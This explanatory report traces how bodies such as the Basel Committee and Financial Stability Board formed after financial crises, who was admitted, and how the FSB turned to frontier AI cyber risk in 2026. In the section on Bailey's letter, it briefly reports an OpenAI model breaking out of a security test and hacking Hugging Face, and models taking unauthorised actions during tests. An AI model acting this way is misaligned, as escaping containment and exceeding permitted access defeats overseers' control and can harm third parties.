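# International Bodies for AI Governance After a Major Incident: When They Form and Who Is Admitted

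## What a coordinating body is and why crises lead to new ones

On 15 September 2008 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and banks in much of the world stopped lending to one another. On 2 April 2009, 199 days later, the leaders of the G20, a group of large advanced and emerging economies, met in London and founded the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Finance ministries, central banks and bank supervisors use it to watch for threats to the financial system and agree on rules to contain them. The G20's *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009) presented the FSB as an expanded version of an existing group, the Financial Stability Forum. G20 countries outside the Forum could now join, as could Spain and the European Commission.

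A coordinating body is a standing group through which authorities of several countries, sometimes with firms, share information, set common standards or act together. A single summit does not qualify, because no permanent office continues its work. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), by contrast, began with a full-time secretary general, a secretariat in Basel and a plan for two full meetings a year. Governments and firms have created coordinating bodies for banking, oil, nuclear power and computer security, often soon after a disaster, and governments are now arguing over one for artificial intelligence (AI).

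Coordinating bodies do up to four jobs. Warning means telling members about a danger early enough for them to react. Emergency action means acting jointly once the danger has arrived, for example by lending money or releasing stocks. Standard-setting means agreeing on rules that each member applies at home, and inspection means checking whether members follow them. *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009), a press release from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, the central banks' own bank), lists a version of each: "early warning exercises", planning for crises that cross borders, a commitment to international financial standards, and periodic peer review, in which experts from other members examine one member.

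The FSB's role in an emergency is limited to planning because it has no money to lend. A body's job affects who needs to be in it. A warning network benefits from every participant who might see trouble first, while an emergency fund mainly needs members who can pay. Inspection depends on consent and on rules about who may block an awkward finding. Under the anti-bribery convention of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, members approve country assessments by "consensus minus one", so the assessed country cannot veto its own report.

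### The three intervals

Three intervals describe how fast a body forms and widens. The time from trigger to convening starts with the crisis or incident that led governments or firms to act and ends at the first meeting where the future founders act together. The time from convening to founding ends on the day the founding members formally set up the body. The time from founding to first widening ends when the body first admits a state or firm that was not a founding member.

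G20 leaders held their first summit in November 2008, about two months after Lehman failed. According to the FSB's history, they used the summit to call on its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, to enlarge its membership. The London summit followed four and a half months later.

Both the start and end dates are debatable. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London think tank Chatham House, dates the same crisis to 2007–08 and traces it to the collapse of the American market in risky mortgages, which would put the start well before Lehman's bankruptcy. The end date could also be later, because the G20 leaders endorsed the FSB's charter only on 25 September 2009, 375 days after the bankruptcy, and the FSB became an association under Swiss law only in January 2013. The Forum had been meeting since April 1999, so the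 199 days measure how long governments took to enlarge and strengthen a group they already had. Creating a body from nothing could easily take longer.

### Who takes part, and on what terms

A member shares in the body's decisions. An observer may attend meetings but takes no part in decisions. An adviser is a firm or expert that the body consults under set rules but does not admit as a member. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear agency linked to the United Nations, has long had a safety advisory group of this kind. Everyone else is an outsider.

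Members may have unequal representation. In the FSB's plenary, the number of seats a country has reflects the size of its economy and financial markets. The chair may also invite non-members to a meeting, and working groups may include them.

Countries outside a coordinating body are still expected to follow its rules. In London, the G20 leaders called on all jurisdictions, members or not, to follow international standards on bank supervision, tax and money laundering, and said they were ready to act against those that fell short on tax transparency. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the countries left out of the negotiations had governance imposed on them, and that their exclusion helped entrench inequities that persist today.

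A club is a body whose members choose who may join. A universal body, such as the United Nations, is open to every state that accepts its rules. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that when universal bodies negotiate by consensus, the result tends towards whatever the least willing state will accept. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, falls between the two. According to its *A Guide To Committees, Groups, and Clubs* (2022), the IMF has 190 member countries, but the committee of ministers and governors that steers it has 24 members, so most countries share a representative.

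The G7 and the G10 are two of the three clubs that recur in this history. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and has held yearly summits since 1975. The G10 is a group of rich countries that agreed in 1962 to lend to the IMF when the IMF's own money might not be enough. It expanded in 1964, when Switzerland joined, and has kept the name G10 with eleven members. Its observers are the Bank for International Settlements, the European Commission, the IMF and the OECD.

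The G20 brings together 19 countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. It began in 1999, after the financial crises of the late 1990s, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Heads of government did not meet as the G20 until November 2008. Its membership could have been different. A group of 22 economies met in April 1998 and a group of 33 in March 1999, and the G20 replaced both later in 1999. Hong Kong, Malaysia, Poland, Singapore and Thailand belonged to both earlier groups but were left out of the G20, even though the Asian crisis of 1997 had started in Thailand.

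Bodies also differ in their legal basis. A treaty body rests on an agreement that legally binds its parties, while an informal body rests on a charter or communiqué and its decisions are not legally binding. The FSB and these three clubs are informal. The Paris Club, a group of creditor governments that renegotiates the debts of countries in difficulty, is also informal. It has no legal basis, but by 2022 it and related groups had concluded 477 agreements covering 101 debtor countries.

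Treaties usually take longer. An undated post on the AI policy blog The Option Space notes that states negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea for nine years, and that the ban on landmines took 14 months even with methods designed for speed. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, however, states adopted two conventions within five months, with the IAEA already in place to draft them.

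### Why crises lead to new bodies

Simon Chesterman, a professor at the National University of Singapore, doubts that governments would build much of this without a shock. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on AI governance, he writes, "Major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis." He cites as examples the League of Nations after the First World War, the United Nations after the Second, and the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Wilkinson and colleagues make the slightly weaker claim that international regimes have rarely come from foresight alone.

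Chesterman claims that a crisis is necessary for a new coordinating body to form. A crisis may not be sufficient, though, and the response can be slow. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Chesterman's claim also depends on what counts as a crisis. He cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as proof that swift action is sometimes possible. Scientists set out the danger in 1974, researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments signed the protocol two years later. It is unclear whether such a discovery is a crisis. The Option Space treats the hole as a "warning shot", an event that makes a future risk vivid. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, a book by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues on how advocates use crises, treats calling something a crisis as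 a political act, because people compete over whether to apply the label. Anyone who applies it loosely enough in hindsight can make Chesterman's claim true of almost any institution.

The explanation for why crises lead to new bodies comes from political science, mainly from John Kingdon. In a 1984 book, he described three streams that run through government largely independently of one another. These are problems competing for attention, proposals that experts are working on, and politics, which includes elections, interest groups and the public mood. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens for a short time, making major change possible. A disaster can open such a window, and Kingdon called a disaster that does so a focusing event. Thomas Birkland later defined the term more strictly, as *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains. Under his definition,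 the event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come, and the harm falls on a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much effect one will have.

A crisis first shifts attention. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of these "focusing events" change which issues dominate debate in their field. Some organised groups then try to widen the issue, while others try to contain it.

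Next, the interests that had been blocking change lose some of their power. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis shortens the time for decisions, weakens vetoes and temporarily concentrates authority in a few hands. DeLeo and colleagues give an American example. Congress had been deadlocked over oil pollution for years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

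Finally, officials turn to a proposal that already exists. Workable solutions take years or decades to mature and attention is brief, so by the time the window opens, in Kingdon's words, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, stresses that this is counterintuitive, since people expect governments to find a problem and then devise a solution. "Policy entrepreneurs" are the people who have a draft ready and push it at the right moment. The FSB fits this pattern well, because the G20 leaders could enlarge the existing Forum.

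Crises often fail to change policy. DeLeo and colleagues observe that school shootings in the United States command attention but seldom change policy, because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. They also cite research in which windows for policy change opened after experience of a problem had accumulated, and a single event was usually not enough. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a review of this literature, Signé (2026) notes that some scholars now distinguish an "agenda window", in which a proposal gets a hearing, from a later "decision window", in which it must survive vetoes and party bargaining.

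That second stage is presumably harder for international bodies, because several governments have to be ready at once. Kingdon based his theory on the US federal government, and there is much less evidence that it applies to agreements between states. The Option Space compared cases and found that agreement was more likely when a competent institution already existed, the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, political incentives aligned and solutions were available. Chernobyl met those conditions. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 did no harm abroad and led to no international agreement. The list is plausible, but The Option Space drew it from a handful of famous cases and did not test it on others.

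### Why AI makes membership harder

A bank regulator can send examiners into a bank and order it to change course. The FSB could therefore leave banks out, because the central bank governor, head of supervision and deputy finance minister who speak for a country have authority over its banks between them. Few governments have comparable authority over frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the companies that build the models, make the chips and run the data centres are overwhelmingly in the United States and China, although one they name, the chipmaker TSMC, is Taiwanese. They also write that regulators mostly rely on what developers report about themselves or on access that developers grant voluntarily. The British government gave its AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models, £100 million over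 two years, while industry estimates put the largest data-centre companies' capital spending at $527 billion for 2026 alone.

An AI body modelled on the Financial Stability Board would include many governments with no frontier developer to supervise and two, the United States and China, with nearly all of them. An agreement without those two would be easier to reach but would cover few frontier developers. Including them would give a say to two governments that, in Wilkinson and colleagues' judgement, cannot accept enforceable terms at present, because the United States has no incentive to constrain its own industry by international agreement and China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential models. Most other states have been less involved in AI governance. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven G7 members had joined all seven of the most important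 AI governance initiatives, while about a hundred countries had joined none.

The companies pose a separate difficulty, because as members they would help to write the rules they must obey, but without them the body would lack much of the information it needs. They are also well placed to influence policy when a crisis makes change possible. Signé summarises research that describes large technology firms as "super policy entrepreneurs", able to promote certain problems over others, supply the solutions and pay for the lobbying. When the UN Security Council discussed the dangers of AI in 2026, company chiefs briefed it, and the only speaker from outside both industry and government was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to a former OECD chief of staff writing in IPS Journal.

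Chesterman does not think states have lost control. American limits on advanced chip exports show that Washington can still restrict who builds frontier systems. But in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN members committed to bringing their own technology laws into line with human rights law, and only "called on" companies to respect human rights.

Even for governments, it is unclear which officials should attend. The former OECD official says the Basel Committee, the forum of bank supervisors, succeeded because its members hold roughly the same job at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, and none of those ministries can investigate or punish companies for what they do in the market.

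## Bank supervisors and finance ministries: the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose members do roughly the same job in their own countries, was formed after the failure of Bankhaus I.D. Herstatt, a private bank in Cologne. Herstatt had speculated heavily on exchange rates, which swung widely after the post-war system of fixed rates collapsed in early 1973. In March 1974 a special audit found open currency positions of about 2 billion Deutsche marks, 80 times the bank's own limit. By June the bank had lost about 470 million marks on foreign exchange. On 26 June 1974 the West German banking supervisor withdrew Herstatt's licence and ordered the bank into liquidation.

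### How Herstatt's counterparties lost their dollars

The time of day when the supervisor closed the bank caused most of the international damage. A currency trade involves two payments, and in 1974 each went through the banking system of the country that issued the currency. Suppose a London bank had agreed to sell Herstatt 25 million marks for 10 million dollars, close to the exchange rate at the time, with both payments due on 26 June.

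During the German banking day the London bank paid its 25 million marks to Herstatt through the German interbank system, and it could not take the payment back. Herstatt could pay the dollars only after banks opened in New York, from its account at Chase Manhattan, the correspondent bank that made dollar payments on its behalf. At 3.30 p.m. in Germany (10.30 a.m. in New York), after the German payment system had closed for the day, the supervisor shut Herstatt. Chase stopped paying dollars out of Herstatt's account, and the London bank became one of the insolvent bank's creditors.

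Bankers call this settlement risk, or Herstatt risk, and it is far larger than the ordinary risk of a currency trade. If Herstatt had failed a day earlier, the London bank would have kept its marks and looked for another buyer. A 2 per cent move in the exchange rate in the meantime would have cost it about 200,000 dollars. Because Herstatt failed between the two payments, the whole 10 million dollars was at risk.

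Banks that had never traded with Herstatt suffered too. In New York, banks refused to send payments until they were sure they had received the money owed to them. Over the next three days, the gross value of payments passing through the city's clearing system fell by an estimated 60 per cent.

### The Basel Committee

The central bank governors of the G10 already met about once a month at the BIS in Basel, so no government had to call them together. On 10 September 1974, 76 days after Herstatt closed, they issued a joint statement that central banks had the means to lend to troubled banks in the international markets and would do so if necessary. In October a second bank with large currency losses, Franklin National of New York, failed. By the end of the year, about six months after Herstatt closed, the governors had set up a standing committee of bank supervisors. It first met in February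 1975 under George Blunden of the Bank of England.

The Committee's twelve founding members were the eleven G10 countries and Luxembourg, which was presumably included because so many foreign banks did business there. A country could send its central bank and, if a separate agency supervised banks, that agency too.

No treaty created the Committee, and its decisions have no legal force. Members promise to apply its standards through their own laws and regulations. In its early decades it reported to the G10 governors and needed their support before putting proposals to outside organisations.

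Its first important product was the Concordat of September 1975, which divided responsibility for supervising banks that operate abroad. The basic principle was that no foreign office of a bank should escape supervision, and that the authorities of the host country (where the office is) and the home country (where the parent bank is) shared the responsibility. The host authority took the lead on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay what it owes today. For solvency, whether a bank's assets exceed its debts, the lead authority depended on the type of office. The home authority led for a branch because it is legally part of its parent. The host authority led for a subsidiary because it is a separate company, although the home authority had to take account of the parent's exposure to it.

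The Concordat addressed a broader worry that Herstatt's failure had exposed, that nobody had agreed who should supervise banks across borders. It would not have saved Herstatt itself, which made its losses mainly in Cologne under a single national supervisor. Its wording also left a gap, which became obvious when Banco Ambrosiano of Milan collapsed in 1982. Ambrosiano had borrowed heavily through a Luxembourg holding company. The Italian authorities declined to stand behind that company's debts, and the Luxembourg authorities held that it was not a bank and so not theirs to supervise. In 1983 the Committee rewrote the Concordat to make home authorities responsible for supervising a banking group as a whole.

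Governments created a coordinating body within six months of Herstatt's failure, but settlement risk took much longer to reduce. In 1996 the G10 central banks pressed the industry to act, and in September 2002, 28 years after the failure, a group of large private banks opened CLS Bank to reduce the risk. Both sides of a trade pay their currencies to CLS, which holds accounts at the central banks concerned and releases each payment only when it has received the other.

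By then the Committee was best known for its rules on capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. The first Basel Accord, published in 1988, required capital of at least 8 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. A loan of 100 dollars to a company counted in full and needed 8 dollars of capital. A mortgage of the same size counted at half its value and needed 4 dollars, while a loan to the government of a rich country needed none. Supervisors from only twelve countries had agreed on the accord, but regulators in more than a hundred eventually adopted it.

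Outsiders did have a limited role. The Committee drafted its 1997 *Core Principles*, a list of what any competent banking supervisor should do, with officials from seven non-member jurisdictions, including China, Mexico and Thailand. The Basel Consultative Group now links the Committee with supervisors from non-members such as Nigeria, Ukraine and Vietnam. But membership stayed closed for 26 years, until Spain joined in 2001. The Committee expanded substantially only in 2009, under outside pressure.

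### The Asian crisis and the Financial Stability Forum

On 2 July 1997 Thailand stopped defending its currency, and within months the crisis had spread to Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea. In April 1998, nine months after the baht fell, the United States convened the G22 in Washington and included all four countries. In October the group published three reports, on openness about financial data, stronger financial systems and managing crises. It never became a standing body. The United States had largely chosen who attended, and smaller European countries resented being excluded.

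By October 1998 the trouble had reached the rich countries. Russia had defaulted on its debt in August, and private creditors had rescued a large American hedge fund in September. The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors then asked Hans Tietmeyer, president of the German central bank, to recommend how to improve cooperation between supervisors. The Forum's trigger is therefore hard to identify. The G7 founded it about 20 months after Thailand's devaluation and six months after Russia's default.

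Tietmeyer reported in February 1999 that each existing organisation watched only part of the system. The IMF followed countries, the Basel Committee followed banks, and separate groups followed securities markets and insurers, so a risk that crossed from one part to another could escape all of them. He proposed a forum rather than a large new institution. It would meet twice a year, with a small secretariat at the BIS, and bring together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors with the international bodies. The G7 approved the plan in Bonn that month, and the Financial Stability Forum first met on 14 April 1999.

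The Forum had 35 seats. The G7 countries held 21 of them, three each, and the rest went to the IMF, the World Bank, the BIS, the OECD and the specialist committees. No emerging economy had a seat of its own.

Tietmeyer's reasons for leaving other countries out were mainly practical. He wanted a group small enough for frank discussion, and the G7 countries contained most of the world's large financial markets. He expected more countries to join over time, and in June 1999 the Forum invited Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Singapore, all significant financial centres. Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea, where the crisis had done the most harm, remained outside, so the Forum was choosing members by the size of their markets rather than by how badly they had been affected.

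Officials in the G7 also tended to blame the crisis on weak supervision and hidden debts in Asia. On that view, emerging economies needed to import expertise from the rich countries. The Forum compiled a list of twelve key standards for all countries to follow, and the IMF and World Bank checked how well countries met such standards. The United States did not complete an IMF assessment of its financial system until 2010. In May 2000 the Forum sorted 42 offshore financial centres into three groups according to the perceived quality of their supervision, and most of them were not represented in the Forum. Emerging economies had seats in the new G20, but it was a place for discussion and wrote no rules for banks.

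### From the Forum to the Board

The Forum was working on the next crisis well before Lehman Brothers failed. It met in Rome in March 2008, and in April it gave the G7 finance ministers a report that identified weaknesses in banks' capital, in credit ratings and in the authorities' readiness to respond. It still had no member from a large emerging economy.

Lehman's bankruptcy in September 2008 changed which countries had to be included. The crisis had begun in the United States and spread first through European banks, which discredited the idea that other countries should learn bank supervision from the G7. The rich countries also needed help, and China held nearly 2 trillion dollars in foreign reserves. Its economy, measured in dollars, had roughly quadrupled since 1999. Leaders met in Washington on 15 November 2008 as the G20, so the excluded countries were present when the decision was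 made. The leaders declared that the Forum "must expand urgently to a broader membership of emerging economies" and told other standard-setting bodies to review their membership promptly.

The Financial Stability Forum agreed to broaden its membership on 12 March 2009, and three weeks later the G20's London summit turned it into the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The summit also agreed to triple the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion, and China offered about $40 billion. The decisions on membership and funding came out of the same negotiation, though the G20 leaders did not describe them as an exchange of money for seats.

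Economic growth would probably have gained the emerging economies admission eventually, but that growth was gradual, and the members of the Forum had lived with the mismatch for years. They corrected it about four months after the leaders demanded it. The Basel Committee, which had admitted one country in its first 34 years, admitted fourteen jurisdictions between March and June 2009.

| Body | Founding members | Countries and jurisdictions admitted later |
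|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee, 1974 | Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States | 2001: Spain. March 2009: Australia, Brazil, China, India, Mexico, Russia, South Korea. June 2009: Argentina, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey. 2014: European Union authorities |
| Financial Stability Forum, 1999 | The G7 countries | 1999: Australia, Hong Kong, Netherlands, Singapore. 2007: Switzerland |
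| Financial Stability Board, 2009 | The Forum's twelve, plus Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Turkey | None |

The FSB widened its membership during the financial crisis, reaching 24 countries and jurisdictions in 2009. It has the same 24 in 2026.

### Seats, reviews and regional groups

Under the FSB's charter, the Plenary decides by consensus. Originally, the G7 countries and Brazil, China, India and Russia had three seats each. Six jurisdictions with mid-sized financial systems, including Australia and Spain, had two each. The remaining seven had one each, and a 2014 review gave Argentina, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey a second.

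The FSB's charter is more specific about how members join than how they leave. Russian authorities remain members but have agreed not to attend meetings at present, which spares the other members a vote on expulsion. In 2011, an expert panel coordinated by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, concluded that the FSB's governance had not kept up with its prominence, and noted that it had no set rules for choosing its chair. The FSB's secretariat is still small, with about 40 staff in 2026, and the BIS pays most of its costs.

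FSB members accept peer review as a condition of membership. A thematic review compares all members on one subject, while a country review examines a single member, usually to see whether it has acted on earlier IMF advice. In both, the secretariat collects questionnaire answers, a team of experts from other members drafts an assessment, and the members discuss it before the FSB publishes it. The FSB cannot fine a member for a bad report and relies instead on embarrassment and on the interest that investors and other regulators may take in the findings.

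Countries without seats take part through six Regional Consultative Groups, which the FSB set up in 2011 and which now cover about 70 jurisdictions. A member and a non-member co-chair each group. The group for Sub-Saharan Africa met in Maseru, Lesotho, in October 2026 under the central bank governors of South Africa, a member, and Zambia, a non-member. It discussed climate data, the effects of AI on cybersecurity and the region's priorities for the FSB's 2027 programme. Participants can send messages to the Plenary but take no part in its decisions. According to its *Governance* page, the FSB has appointed the governor of the Saudi central bank, Ayman Al-Sayari, to advise on increasing the groups' contribution.

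### Banks as lobbyists and advisers

The Basel Committee and the FSB do not admit banks as members but do consult them, usually by publishing a draft, inviting comments for several weeks and then issuing a final text. The second Basel Accord (Basel II) went through three drafts between 1999 and 2003, and the second drew more than 250 comments. The Committee also asked banks to calculate how much capital the proposed formulas would require them to hold, because only the banks had the data.

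The FSB's recent work on AI in finance followed the same procedure. In June 2026 it published a draft list of sound practices for banks and other financial firms that adopt AI, held an online event in July and received about 160 responses. In October it issued the final version with a summary of the comments and the changes it had made.

Critics say this access let banks write their own rules, and their main example is Basel II. It let large banks estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and used those estimates to calculate the banks' required capital. A bank that judged its borrowers safer needed less capital, so it had a reason to be optimistic. When American regulators tried the method on 26 banks in 2005, required capital fell by about 15 per cent overall, although the Committee had intended to keep the total roughly unchanged. The political scientist Ranjit Lall argued in 2012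 that big international banks, through a lobby group called the Institute of International Finance, had reached the Committee early and shaped the rules at the expense of smaller banks and banks in emerging economies.

Kevin Young, another political scientist, replied in the same year with his own study of the Basel II lobbying. He found that the industry had plenty of access but that the Committee often rejected its demands, so access was poor evidence of control. Events after 2008 partly support him. The Institute of International Finance warned in 2010 that tougher capital rules would leave output in the largest economies about 3 per cent lower by 2015, but the Committee still adopted Basel III. In 2017 it also limited how much banks could gain from using their own models, by requiring total risk-weighted assets under those models to be at least 72.5 per cent of the figure under the standard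 method. But the banks won concessions on timing, and in 2013 the Committee softened a new liquidity rule.

Lall's account fits the years before the crisis better, and Young's fits the years after it. This is probably because the banks' influence depended on how many people were paying attention. Few people outside the industry followed the details of credit-risk formulas in the early 2000s, but finance ministers did after the crisis.

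### How far members comply

Members apply the Basel Committee's rules through their own laws, and in 2012 the Committee began grading how well they do so, on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. In December 2014 it judged the United States largely compliant and the European Union materially non-compliant, partly because the EU had exempted some derivatives trades from capital requirements. The EU had helped write the rules, and it faced no penalty for the grade.

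The Basel Committee's liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In 2019 American regulators exempted many mid-sized banks from all or part of it. Silicon Valley Bank was one of them, and it collapsed in March 2023 after customers tried to withdraw 42 billion dollars in a day. The Federal Reserve's inquiry found that the full ratio would have applied to the bank under the earlier rules.

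The FSB's recent evaluations of its members are no more flattering. Its October 2025 interim review (FSB, 2025) showed that members had not fully, promptly or consistently carried out the G20's reforms. The FSB later called the slowdown worrisome. The following year's report attributed the problems mainly to national circumstances, such as legal systems, market structure and political capacity, but also found that the way the FSB developed its policies sometimes caused difficulties. Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, leads the review. He was also the Federal Reserve's head of supervision when it made the 2019 change, so he is judging a system he helped to run.

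A peer review published in October 2026 gives a more exact measure. It covers temporary funding for failing banks that the authorities want to keep open while they restructure them. Such a bank needs large-scale funding as well as new capital, because depositors and trading partners may keep withdrawing money until confidence returns. The FSB adopted a standard for these funding arrangements in 2011. Fifteen years later, only four of the 19 jurisdictions reviewed complied fully, according to the FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, a speech by the head of the EU's agency for failing banks. The EU's banking union was not among the four. John Schindler, the FSB's secretary general, said that about half of the jurisdictions had material gaps.

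Even so, banks hold much more capital than they did in 2008, and Schindler credits the reforms with making the system more resilient. Compliance is weakest where a rule would commit public money in advance or where a domestic industry objects, and a body without legal force can do least in those cases.

### Bailey's letter on frontier AI

Bank supervisors began to worry about frontier AI in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. Within days, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, said that Anthropic might have found a way "to crack the whole cyber risk world open". In May, Palyekar and Parashuraman of Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic would brief FSB members, at Bailey's request, on the weaknesses Mythos had found.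 Like a bank, Anthropic would give the FSB information without holding a seat.

On 31 August 2026 the FSB published a two-page letter from Bailey to the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, who were meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. The attention to AI was new, since his two previous letters had concentrated on the Middle East conflict and private credit, as Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* pointed out. He called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the "most immediate concern" among the dangers these models pose to finance.

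The argument is that capable models make it cheaper and faster to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and that one successful attack could stop several banks at once because many depend on the same few outside providers. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, compares the letter with a scenario in the British government's register of national risks. In that scenario, attackers overwrite the data that financial infrastructure depends on, restoration could take years, and customers withdraw their money because they no longer trust their account balances. In June 1974, New York's banks similarly held back payments because they could not tell who would pay them.

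Shared dependence can disrupt financial firms even without an attack. On 20 October a failure at a Google data centre in London interrupted card payments, transfers and withdrawals at the online bank Revolut and disrupted several other financial firms. Bailey recommends that firms prepare to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed on them, and practise for several firms failing at once.

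Bailey also looked beyond finance and judged that many jurisdictions lack "the protocols in place to manage the development, release and deployment" of frontier models (quoted in Fitzgerald 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). He wrote that safe release on a global basis should "in my view be a priority" (quoted in Vasques 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). He reasoned that an incident could start in one country and do its harm in another, so differences in national law and in the capacity to recover were themselves a weakness. The Concordat rested on a similar argument, that a gap in one country's supervision endangers the others.

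Bailey did not mention a specific incident. Shortly before his letter, an OpenAI model had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Martin also cites unauthorised actions by models during tests at Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute. The FSB's interest came before these events, although the letter makes sense as a response to them. The FSB's Plenary had discussed frontier models and cyberattacks on 1 June, and the United States requested the sound practices on AI as the G20's president for 2026.

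Bailey's words on model release were a personal appeal. The FSB has been careful about what it can do, saying in its press release on the letter that it was considering steps "within its mandate and expertise" (FSB, 2026). Its members have authority over banks, insurers and markets but not AI developers.

The FSB's work on AI so far is aimed at financial firms that use the technology. In October it completed twelve sound practices, which recommend that firms' boards take responsibility for AI, keep humans overseeing it, include AI attacks in their cyber exercises and manage their dependence on outside suppliers. Schindler described the practices as a flexible toolkit "rather than as minimum standards". The practice on suppliers might reach AI companies indirectly, since a bank that has to ask about a model's performance, data quality and backup arrangements will put those questions to the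 company that sells it. The effect depends on whether the bank can switch to another supplier, and there are few frontier developers.

*FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that AI will stay on the FSB's agenda. The Plenary met in Basel on 16 and 17 November and said in a statement that advanced AI models had increased the risks to the financial system, according to the Japanese news report *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Members also worried that companies borrowing to build AI infrastructure might be unable to repay. They made AI one of their priorities for 2027, when the United Kingdom takes over the G20 presidency. American and Chinese authorities each hold three seats in the Plenary, an arrangement that few forums on AI have. The FSB also has to find wording that all its members accept, and a note to editors below the November statement explains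 that some jurisdictions use other terms for AI, including "super intelligence".

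## Rescues negotiated with private banks: Long-Term Capital Management and the Vienna Initiative

Banks have no seat on the Basel Committee or the Financial Stability Board, whose members already have legal authority over banks. In New York in 1998 and Vienna in 2009, the authorities invited competing banks to negotiate because they wanted the banks to put up money or keep lending when no law obliged them to.

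### Long-Term Capital Management

Private creditors rescued Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund, in September 1998, a month after Russia's default. The fund was a lightly regulated investment partnership for wealthy clients, and it bet that unusual gaps between related prices would close. For example, if corporate bonds looked cheap next to US Treasury bonds, it bought corporate bonds and sold borrowed Treasuries, making money if the prices moved back towards each other.

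The gaps were small, so the fund borrowed heavily to profit from them. According to Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, it had about 30 dollars of debt for every dollar of capital at the end of 1997. At that ratio, a fall of little more than 3 per cent in the value of its assets would wipe out its capital. After Russia defaulted, investors around the world sold risky bonds and bought Treasuries, and the gaps widened in almost every market where LTCM had bet they would narrow. The fund lost 44 per cent of its value in August. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, put the loss between January and September at almost 90 per cent of its capital.

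LTCM had more than 75 counterparties, the banks and securities firms that lent to it or traded with it, and they held collateral against what it owed. If it defaulted, each could immediately cancel its contracts and sell the collateral. One firm doing this would probably recover its money, but if dozens did it on the same day, they would be selling the same securities into a falling market, and the collateral would no longer cover the debts.

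William McDonough (1998), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Congress that some counterparties might have lost several billion dollars if LTCM had failed. He was more worried about investors who had never dealt with LTCM, because forced sales would also have lowered the prices of their holdings, and some credit markets might have stopped working for a day or more. He said he might have judged the danger differently if markets had not just been through the Russian shock.

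LTCM had been looking for new capital since late August. A single firm that rescued it would have borne all the risk, while the other counterparties benefited without contributing. Bankers also studied whether firms could take the fund's bonds and shares onto their own books, and concluded that the positions were too big.

### Four days in September

The Federal Reserve had no regulatory authority over hedge funds. On Sunday 20 September, officials from the New York Fed and the Treasury visited LTCM's offices in Connecticut and found that its positions were much larger than the market assumed. Early on Tuesday, Peter Fisher of the New York Fed met Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, which he had picked because they knew most about the fund and had a strong interest in a solution. The three agreed to add UBS, a Swiss bank. By evening the four had drafted a plan for a joint purchase,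 which they presented to 13 firms at 8.30 p.m. The firms could not agree on how much each should pay.

Talks resumed on Wednesday morning, but McDonough soon suspended them because a group led by the investor Warren Buffett had made a rival bid. The group offered to buy out the owners for $250 million and put $3.75 billion into the fund. Goldman Sachs was in this group and was also one of the four firms drafting the joint plan. LTCM's partners had until 12.30 p.m. to answer and did not accept, reportedly for legal reasons. The other firms returned to the joint plan, and by about 6 p.m. fourteen of them had agreed to put in $3.625 billion for 90 per cent of the fund.

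Eleven firms paid $300 million each: Bankers Trust, Barclays, Chase, Credit Suisse First Boston, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley, Salomon Smith Barney and UBS. Société Générale paid $125 million, and Lehman Brothers and Paribas paid $100 million each.

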